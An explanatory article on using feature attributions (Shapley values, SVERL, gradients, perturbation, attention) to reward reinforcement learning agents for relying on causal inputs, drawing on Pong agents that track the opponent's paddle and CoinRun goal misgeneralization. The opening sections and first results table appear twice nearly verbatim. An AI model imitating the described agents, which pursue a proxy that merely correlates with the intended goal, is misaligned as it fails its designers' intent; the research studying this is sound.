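# Using feature attributions to reward a reinforcement learning agent for the right reasons

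## Why a correct action is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule rewards good results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers train game players, robots and language models this way. The reward usually depends only on what the agent did and what resulted, not on which parts of the input led it to act that way. An agent can therefore score very well while relying on something that merely happens to accompany the right answer. One proposed remedy is to measure which inputs drove each decision and let that measurement affect the reward.

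### States, actions and rewards

Atari Pong is a simple reinforcement learning problem. Two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen and knock a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. The match ends when either side has scored 21 times, so the agent's final score is between −21 and 21.

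A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment. In Pong, the agent usually receives it as the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. An *input feature* is any part of that input that we can name and vary, such as a single pixel or, in a coarser description, the height of the ball. An *action* is a move the agent can make, which in Pong is up, down or stay. The *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s, and in modern systems it is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. A *reward* is the number the environment gives the agent after a step. The *return*, G, is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the end of the game, though many algorithms multiply later rewards by a factor such as 0.99 per step. The *action value* or *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the average return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows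 its policy from then on.

Some algorithms learn the Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly, through a *policy-gradient update*. The agent plays for a while, and for each action it took, the algorithm compares the return that followed with a baseline b, the return one could have expected from that state anyway. A second network, the critic, often supplies the baseline. The weights then change by

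Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a small step size and the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more probable. An action that earned more than expected becomes more likely, and one that earned less becomes less likely. All the news about whether the decision was a good one arrives through the single number G − b.

### The opponent's paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that won Pong by watching something other than the ball, even though the game seems impossible to win without watching it. The researchers had built the agents so that a person could read their reasoning. Each agent first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Functions written by people then compute relations between the objects, such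 as distance and speed, and a small neural network chooses an action from those relations. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. The "bottleneck" in the title is the requirement that all information used to choose an action pass through these named quantities.

When the researchers read the tree of a successful Pong agent, they saw that it chose its moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle at every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean that the two heights always moved together along a straight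 line. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, which compare only rank order, were 99.5% and 96.4%. The researchers also point out that the ball flickers in the Atari rendering, which may make the paddle more reliable to track.

When an agent decides where to put its paddle, the ball's height is a *causal feature* because it affects which move is best, and would still do so if every accidental correlation disappeared. The height of the opponent's paddle is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the best move in training but doesn't affect which move is best. An agent that makes the correct move because of the opponent's paddle is *right for the wrong reasons*, a phrase that reverses the name of a 2017 training loss for classifiers.

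The researchers then broke the link by altering the game, in one case making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. This is an *intervention test*, which means changing one input while holding the others fixed to see whether behaviour changes. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks, which had averaged 16.4 points on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play, which averages −20.7 in normal Pong. The deep agents often could not even reach the ball, although it was still visible. Before the test, nobody would have guessed this from their importance maps, which shade the parts of the screen that matter to a decision, because the maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

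In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) give good reason to doubt that this kind of collapse is just a network failing on a screen that looks unfamiliar. They tested six families of agent, all trained on the normal game for 200 million frames, on a milder change in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. No object is missing, and the game is no harder for a person.

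| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, a method that spreads training over many machines. It used a different network from most of the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that details of its training procedure helped, though they did not test this. IMPALA came fifth of six on the normal game, which I find the most telling result in the table.

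## Why a correct action is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards for good results, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers train game players, robots and language models this way. The reward usually depends only on what the agent did and what happened as a result, not on which parts of the input led it to act that way. An agent can therefore score very well while relying on something that merely happens to correlate with the right answer. One proposed remedy is to measure which inputs drove each decision and let that measurement affect the reward.

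### States, actions and rewards

Atari Pong is a simple example of a reinforcement learning problem. Two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen and knock a ball back and forth. The agent moves one paddle and the game's code moves the other. The agent's score rises by one when the ball gets past the opponent and falls by one when the agent misses the ball. The match ends when either side has won 21 points, so final scores run from −21 to 21.

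A *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment. In Pong, the agent usually receives it as the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. An *input feature* is any part of that input that can be named and varied, such as a single pixel or, in a coarser description, the height of the ball. An *action* is one of the moves available to the agent, which in Pong are up, down and stay. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives each action a its probability in state s. In modern systems it is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. A *reward* is the number the agent receives from the environment after a step. The *return*, G, is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the end of the game, and many algorithms shrink later rewards by a factor such as 0.99 per step. The *action value* or *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes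 action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Some algorithms learn the Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly, through a *policy-gradient update*. The agent plays for a while, and for each action it took, the algorithm compares the return that followed with a baseline b, the return one could have expected from that state anyway. A second network, the critic, often supplies the baseline. The weights then change by

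Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a small step size and the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more probable. An action that earned more than expected becomes more likely, and one that earned less becomes less likely. All the news about whether the decision was a good one arrives through the single number G − b.

### The opponent's paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that won Pong by watching something other than the ball, although the game seems impossible to win that way. The researchers had built the agents so that a person could read their reasoning. Each agent first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Functions written by people then compute relations between the objects, such as distance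 and speed, and a small neural network chooses an action from those relations. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. The "bottleneck" in the title is the requirement that all information used to choose an action pass through these named quantities.

When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of a Pong agent, they saw that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball at every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean that the two heights always moved together along a straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's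 correlations, which compare only rank order, were 99.5% and 96.4%. The ball also flickers in the Atari rendering, which may make the paddle more dependable to look at.

When an agent decides where to put its paddle, the ball's height is a *causal feature* because it affects which move is best, and would still do so if every accidental correlation disappeared. The height of the opponent's paddle is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the best move in training but doesn't affect which move is best. An agent that makes the correct move because of the opponent's paddle is *right for the wrong reasons*, a phrase adapted from "right for the right reasons", the name of a 2017 training loss for classifiers.

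The researchers then broke the link in one altered game by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. This is an *intervention test*, which changes one input and holds the others fixed to see whether behaviour changes. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks, which had averaged 16.4 points on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play (an average of −20.7 in normal Pong). The deep agent failed even to catch the ball, which was still visible. Its importance map, which shades the parts of the screen that matter to a decision, had shown no sign of this problem, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles as one would hope.

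Any network may fail on a screen that looks unfamiliar, but Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, give reason to doubt that this explains this kind of collapse. They tested six kinds of agent that had learned only the normal game, using a gentler change in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent.

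| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, a method designed for training spread over many machines. Blüml and colleagues suggest that details of its training procedure helped, though they did not isolate the cause. IMPALA came fifth of six on the normal game, so anyone choosing an agent by its training score would have rejected the only one that could still win.

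People did not have this trouble. In the same study, about 130 volunteers each practised one of 15 Atari games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and an altered version. Average scores were higher on the altered version for 13 of the games, including Pong, and lower only for Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents could fail even when a change made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 points to zero when the researchers stopped all the cars.

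The best evidence that the paddle caused the failure comes from retraining the readable agent without it. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects that the agent receives, and the retrained agent could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. Knowing where the opponent is helps in principle, but this agent won without knowing, by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch.

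### Why the score cannot separate the two policies

On the normal game, the readable agents scored 17.2 with the opponent's paddle in their input and 17.5 without it. The agents that could see the paddle relied on it, but nobody could have told this from the scores, because the difference was much smaller than the spread of nearly 2 points between runs.

A toy version of the policy shows why training does not correct the fault. Let x₁ be the height of the ball relative to the agent's own paddle, and x₂ the height of the opponent's paddle relative to the same point. Suppose the agent moves either up or down, and that the probability of moving up is

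p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

with one weight for each feature. While the opponent follows the ball perfectly, x₁ equals x₂, and p depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. A policy with weights (1, 0), which watches the ball, and a policy with weights (0, 1), which watches the opponent, then choose every action with the same probability in every state. They collect the same rewards on average, and they have the same returns and Q-values.

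The update cannot distinguish between the two inputs either. The gradients of log p for the first and second weights are (1 − p)x₁ and (1 − p)x₂ when the agent moves up, and −px₁ and −px₂ when it moves down. The two gradients are equal in each case, so every update adds the same amount to both weights and the difference between them stays at its random initial value. More training on the same game makes the agent better at Pong without changing its reasons.

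Real agents are more complicated than this, and the complications can favour the wrong feature. Suppose the ball vanishes from some frames, so that x₁ is zero there. On those frames the update changes only w₂, and if following the paddle earns points, the weight on the paddle grows faster than the weight on the ball. The correlation in the real game is also slightly imperfect, because the opponent lags behind the ball. In principle, this gives an agent that watches the ball an advantage, but only when following the lagging paddle would lose a point. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be slightly out of position and still return the ball.

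The *task reward*, the part of the reward that depends on what the action achieved, scores Pong correctly. But while the correlation holds, it depends only on whether the action is right, not on whether the agent chose it for the right reasons.

### Brake lights and coins

Researchers first met this problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive from the same images, except that the dashboard is masked for the second. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. The second network drives better even though it has less information. This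 problem is now called *causal confusion*.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in several tasks, including Pong, by printing the expert's previous action on the screen as a small number. In recorded play, the previous action is a good guide to the next one. In Pong, a network given this number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings more accurately than a network without it, but played worse. They also reprint results from earlier driving experiments in a realistic video game, which showed the same pattern. A network that also received the car's past positions fitted held-out data better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network.

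"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains one network that can work with any subset of the input features, lets it act under different subsets, and keeps the subset that earns the highest return. This works for the brake light because the misleading correlation holds only while the expert drives. Once the network drives, the light follows the network's own braking, and relying on it reduces the return. In Pong with its usual opponent, the correlation persists because the opponent follows the ball whoever controls the other paddle. An agent that learns by playing can therefore keep relying on the opponent's position without losing reward.

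The CoinRun experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) resemble Pong in this respect. The agent starts at the left of a platform level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

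An agent that runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the training, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a gap that might only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimate of future return on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised the estimate a great deal. When they made the end wall passable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there.

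"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a maze experiment in which an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It mostly chose the gem. The training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered, so someone would have had to supply that information separately. This suggests that whether an agent acts for "the wrong reason" sometimes depends on what the designer intended.

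More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. But the designer must know which correlation to break and be able to break it, which is harder for a kitchen robot than for a video game. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, gives the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

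Deleting the misleading feature, as in the repaired Pong agent, requires an input that comes as a list of named objects. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a milder measure, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and observed that agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent. Changing the reward can therefore change an agent's reasons, but this reward was written by hand for Pong and depends on where the paddle is, regardless of what the agent was looking at. A more direct approach is to attribute each decision to its inputs, by computing a number for how much each input feature contributed to the action, and to adjust the reward accordingly. A correct move driven by the ball then gets a larger reward than the same move driven by the opponent's paddle.

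## Measuring which inputs drove an action

Most methods for computing these numbers, called *attributions*, come from work on classifiers, which turn one input into one label. An agent has several outputs that someone might want to explain, and a feature can matter a lot for one and not at all for another.

### What the numbers should explain

A feature attribution can explain the probability π(a | s) of the action the agent chose, an estimate of future reward such as the Q-value, or the return the agent actually collects. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats these as separate targets and calls them behaviour, predictions and outcomes.

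Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that navigates by road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and reaches its goal. It loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to the goal by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. They then calculate how much the direction and the distance each contribute to each target, using a method explained below.

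| Target | Each feature's contribution, first junction | Each feature's contribution, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Actual return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The sign determined the turn at the first junction, so both features get credit for the behaviour. They get no credit for the return, because the other turn would have been just as good. An observer who knows the car's habits but can't see the sign would predict a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the sign lowers the prediction to 8, so the two features share an attribution of −0.5 for the prediction.

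An attribution of the Q-value can therefore pick out features that played no part in the choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, an earlier paper by the same team (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), gives a clear example. In a small grid where north is the best move everywhere, an agent doesn't need to know its position to choose a move. Its y coordinate still receives an attribution of −0.5 in the starting row, because knowing it changes the predicted return.

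The opposite error happens in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and no square gets any credit, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. If the target is the actual return instead, the opponent's two squares get the most credit, since an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

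To reward an agent for choosing an action for the right reasons, a designer needs to explain the choice, so the action's probability is the natural quantity to attribute to the inputs. An agent that learns Q-values has no explicit probabilities, but the designer can compute some with the *softmax*, which divides exp(Q(s, a)) by the sum of the exponentiated Q-values of all actions. A change that raises every Q-value by the same amount leaves these probabilities unchanged. The chosen action's probability alone doesn't show how an input shifts probability among the other actions. In another of the 2023 grids, the x coordinate contributes more than the y coordinate to the probability of the best move in one state, but the two contribute equally to performance because knowing x also makes the worst move more likely.

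### Shapley values

The method behind the road-sign table comes from game theory. Suppose that parties A and B each hold 49 of the 100 seats in a parliament, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. The parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party that gives the coalition its majority gets the credit. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the credit always goes to the second party to join. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders. A party's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all orders, which here is one third for each party, despite the difference in seats.

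For a set of n features, let v(C) be the model's output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Features that always add the same amount must get equal credit, and a feature that never adds anything must get zero. When a model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

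These conditions determine how to divide the credit once v is known, but they leave open how to define v. A policy network needs a value for every input, so defining v requires choosing what replaces a hidden feature. One option is to draw a value from the agent's other experience, regardless of the visible features. Researchers call this the independent, marginal or off-manifold approach. The other option is to draw only from states that match the visible features, which they call the conditional or on-manifold approach.

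The choice matters in Pong. Suppose the ball and the opponent are each either up (+1) or down (−1), both positions are equally common, and the two are always in the same position. The policy outputs the opponent's position and never reads the ball. Both are now up, so the output is 1.

| Features revealed | v, filled in independently | v, filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
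| Ball only | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, revealing the ball adds nothing whether it comes first or second, and revealing the opponent always adds 1, so the Shapley values are 0 for the ball and 1 for the opponent. With conditional filling, the opponent's position can be inferred from the ball's, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5, so the ball gets half the credit even though the policy ignores it.

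A policy that watches the ball also gets 0.5 and 0.5, because the conditional calculation only uses the network's outputs in the two states that really occur. Even a network with random weights gives the two features equal attributions, though their size and sign may differ. The ball's share of the total attribution is one half in every case, so if the designer wants the agent to rely on the ball, the agent can't increase that share by learning to watch it. With larger inputs too, two policies that act identically in every state they visit always have identical conditional attributions, so these attributions can't supply the information that is missing from the task reward.

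Independent filling does separate the two policies, but only by asking the network about situations it has never met. Let u be its output when the ball is up and the opponent is down, and w its output when the ball is down and the opponent is up. If the network is correct in both real states, the Shapley values with both features up are

ball: (4 + u − 3w) / 8  opponent: (4 + w − 3u) / 8

The policy that follows the opponent has u = −1 and w = 1, which gives attributions of 0 and 1, while the policy that follows the ball has u = 1 and w = −1, which gives 1 and 0. The attributions differ only because u and w differ. In a real network, these outputs are by-products of training, since no reward depended on them. A network that happens to output 0 in both unseen states gets an even split again.

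### What SVERL recommends, and its case against earlier work

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. They mainly use conditional filling and weight states by how often the policy visits them. For behaviour, this means

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

which is the average probability of action a over the visited states S that match the current state s on the features in C. To explain the return, they let the agent act on this averaged policy whenever it is in the state under study and on its normal policy everywhere else.

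Beechey and colleagues argue that a network's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They acknowledge that independent filling's main attraction is always giving an unused feature zero, but they think this matters little in practice because neural networks tend to use every available input to some degree. They cite other researchers who prefer independent filling for this property. SVERL works with either version, and its designers leave the choice to the user.

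The case for independent filling is stronger when the goal is to reward right reasons, because the designer wants to know which features the policy uses. Conditional attributions measure which features contain the information that the policy acts on. In Pong, both the ball and the opponent contain it, so these attributions don't show which one the policy uses. In the road sign example, conditional filling gives the arrow and the distance equal credit even if the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance, because either feature is enough to tell the two junctions apart.

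Beechey and colleagues, who designed SVERL, also objected in 2023 to how earlier studies had used SHAP, a popular Python package for approximating Shapley values. The package offered only independent filling, so those studies had implicitly assumed that the features were unrelated. Several studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function. This explains the agent's forecast and can be badly misleading as an account of its behaviour. Others applied it to the action itself, in games with a fixed list of moves. If a programmer numbers the moves in Pong as up = 0, stay = 1 and down = 2, averaging "up" and "down" produces "stay". Attributing the probability of each action avoids this problem. One earlier study of traffic lights did so, but it didn't specify which states supplied the fill-in values.

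The objections about targets and averaged moves are convincing whatever the attributions are used for. The objection to assuming that features are unrelated is weaker here, because breaking the link between features exposes the Pong agent.

Under conditional filling, SVERL's behaviour attributions for each feature average exactly zero over the states the agent visits. In the Pong example, each feature gets 0.5 when both are up and −0.5 when both are down. An episode summary therefore needs absolute values or shares, computed for each decision before averaging.

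The numbers are also easy to misread. The 2025 paper reports that its predecessor accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates in a taxi game, and explained the swapped values by looking at only some of the feature combinations. Since even the framework's designers found a plausible explanation for swapped numbers, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

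### Making Shapley values affordable

An exact calculation requires v for every subset of the features. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit for exact computation. An Atari agent's input of four 84 by 84 images has 28,224 pixels, so the number of subsets has roughly 8,500 digits.

KernelSHAP, one of the approximations in the SHAP package, tries a sample of subsets instead. For each one, it keeps the visible features and replaces the hidden ones with values from a stored set of examples, called background data, which amounts to independent filling. It runs the model on the result. It then fits a linear formula

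g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if feature j was visible and 0 if it was hidden. The fit gives most weight to subsets with very few or very many visible features, and its coefficients are the approximate Shapley values.

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested how much background data is needed to compute these values. They used a simulated lunar lander and five simulated walking or swimming robots, each with between 8 and 27 input features. They measured error against values computed with 1,000 background examples and found that as few as five examples kept it tolerable. With randomly sampled examples, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Using the centres of clusters as examples gave smaller errors and took negligible extra computation.

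The method was still slow. In the larger environments, attributing 1,000 decisions took hours, or several seconds per decision. Even at one hour per thousand, a million decisions would take about six weeks of processor time, and reinforcement learning often needs many millions. Attributing every decision during training requires a much faster method.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to produce the answers. One network sees a state with some features masked and learns to predict what the policy would do in the full state. Many states look the same after masking, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is exactly the conditional v(C). A separate network takes the full state and outputs an estimate φ̂ᵢ for every feature at once. Its training minimises the average of

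( v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ )²

where ∅ is the empty set, the sum runs over the features in C, and the algorithm draws the subsets with weights that make true Shapley values the best solution. A final correction spreads any remainder equally over the features. Once trained, the system, called FastSVERL, attributes a decision in a single pass through the network.

On a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. On the largest version, with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, training converged after about 1.2 million updates for the masking network and 0.7 million for the Shapley network, similar to the versions with 24 and 30 features. Nobody can compute exact values at that size, so this result shows that training converges but not whether the estimates are accurate.

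In the experiment most relevant to an attribution reward, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped when the agent was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low. An attribution reward computed from a lagging explainer would be based on an earlier version of the agent, and avoiding this could require far more updates to the explainer than to the policy. Replacing the masking network with a single randomly drawn matching state halved total training time and gave smaller errors.

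FastSVERL is faster but still has the Pong problem, because it learns conditional attributions and would give half the credit to the ball the agent ignores. In principle, its Shapley network could instead learn from values of v computed by filling in the missing inputs independently of the known ones.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses the stacked Atari images into 16 learned features, runs SHAP on those, and trains a readable stand-in for the policy, such as a decision tree. This makes the calculation manageable, but a designer can't easily mark one of 16 unnamed features as "the ball". One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents always chose the same action, so its attributions were negligible. A score based on each input's share of the total attribution is meaningless for such an agent, because the total is close to zero.

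### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the toy Pong policy with weights w₁ on the ball and w₂ on the opponent, the gradients of the probability p of moving up are

∂p/∂x₁ = p(1 − p)w₁  ∂p/∂x₂ = p(1 − p)w₂

If a policy depends only on the opponent, its gradient with respect to the ball is zero, as it should be. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust weights, so it is fast enough to run on every decision.

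The factor p(1 − p) is a weakness because it shrinks both gradients to about a thousandth of the weights when the agent is 99.9% sure of its move. Their ratio stays the same in this toy policy, but in a more complex network the gradient can miss a feature altogether. Suppose an output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the feature is now at 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output.

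*Integrated gradients* deal with this by following the output all the way from a neutral baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line between the two inputs. In the example with the flat output and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred gradient computations.

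A drawback of integrated gradients is that it requires choosing a baseline. If the baseline is a black screen, a pixel that is black in the actual image gets zero credit because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if its darkness mattered. The straight line from the baseline to the actual image may also pass through images that the game would never show, such as one with a half-transparent ball.

Gradients also depend on behaviour outside the training data, though less visibly than independent filling does. Suppose c(x₁ − x₂) is added to the weighted sum inside the toy policy. While the ball and the opponent agree, the added term is zero and the policy plays exactly as before, but the effective weight on the ball rises by c and the weight on the opponent falls by c. With c = 1, a policy that uses only the opponent becomes one that uses only the ball. Gradients can therefore distinguish policies that earn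 the same task reward, but for the same reason ordinary training does not fix the gradients' values.

### Changing the input and watching the output

*Perturbation* methods alter part of the input, for example by blurring a patch of the screen or removing a chess piece, and measure how much the output changes. They don't require access to the network's weights, but they must run the network once for each altered part. Blurring an 84 by 84 image around every fifth pixel in each direction takes 289 runs.

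Altering one feature at a time fails when features can substitute for each other. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that turns right if it sees either a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles. Hiding only the arrow or only the distance changes nothing, so both features score zero, even though the car would turn at random if both were hidden. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.25 because it also counts the effect of revealing one feature when both are hidden.

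What to measure is another question. If the Q-value of the chosen action falls after a perturbation, the agent may have lost its reason for choosing that action, or every action may simply look worse. SARFA, the method that *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced, tries to separate these cases. The name stands for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax and computes Δp, the drop in the chosen action's probability. It then looks at the probabilities of the remaining actions relative to each other, and measures how much the perturbation rearranged them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The final score is

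S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),  where K = 1 / (1 + D)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is high only when the chosen action's probability drops a lot and the probabilities of the other actions stay in roughly the same proportion to each other.

Suppose the Q-values in Pong are 3 for up and 1 each for stay and down. Up then has a probability of 0.79. If blurring a patch lowers all three Q-values by 2, the probabilities don't change and the patch scores zero, whereas a method that tracked only the Q-value for up would report a large effect. If blurring lowers only the Q-value for up, from 3 to 1, its probability falls to 0.33. The relative probabilities of stay and down don't change, so D is 0, K is 1 and the score is 0.62.

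SARFA gives a feature less credit if hiding it changes the relative appeal of the alternative actions. This treats the feature as less relevant to the chosen action, which can be wrong. For example, an agent may move up because something dangerous lies below. Hiding the danger makes moving down more attractive relative to staying still, so SARFA reduces the danger's credit even though it drove the decision. A designer who counts such dangers among the right reasons would do better with Δp alone.

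The perturbed image is also usually one the agent has never seen. A grey smudge over the ball may change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the ball. A plausible change, such as moving the ball elsewhere on the screen, would be better, but it requires control over the game and not just the image.

### Attention and the contributions of tokens

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. At each layer, every token position collects information from the others. Position i gives position j a weight

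αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where q and k are vectors of length d that the network computes from the tokens. It then adds up the vectors αᵢⱼvⱼ, in which vⱼ is the information that position j offers. The *attention weights* αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as attributions. They cost almost nothing, since the network computes them anyway.

An attention weight describes how strongly the network reads from a position, but the effect also depends on the vector at that position. For example, one token might have a weight of 0.9 and a vector that would add 0.1 to the chosen action's score, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector that would add 5. Their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the second token has more than five times the effect of the first, with one ninth of the attention.

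Splitting the output by token corrects this. A transformer computes the score of each possible next token, before the softmax, by multiplying its final internal vector h by a fixed vector for that token. And h is largely a sum of what the layers added along the way. Ignoring details such as rescaling, the part that one attention component adds on behalf of position j is

contributionⱼ = αⱼ · (r · W vⱼ)

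where αⱼ is the weight from the last position to position j, W is the component's output matrix and r is the vector for the chosen token. Adding this up over all attention components and layers gives each position a signed contribution to the choice. It takes little more than a normal run of the network.

This calculation still has three limitations. After the first layer, the vector at position j contains information from other positions, so credit assigned to "the patch with the ball" may belong to another patch. Transformers also contain layers that process each position's vector non-linearly, and their effects don't divide neatly among the original tokens. Finally, a token can matter by directing attention elsewhere. In a question about the object on the left, the word "left" may determine which image patch the network attends to but add nothing directly to the answer's score, so the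 patch gets all of the direct credit.

### Checking whether an attribution means anything

No one has a list of correct attributions to compare with, so researchers rely on indirect checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes one for importance maps, also called *saliency maps*. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. The paper's example is the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) and so changes with the weights. In a real network, the researchers randomise layers individually or cumulatively and compare the maps before and after. A related check is to retrain the network on the same images with shuffled labels.

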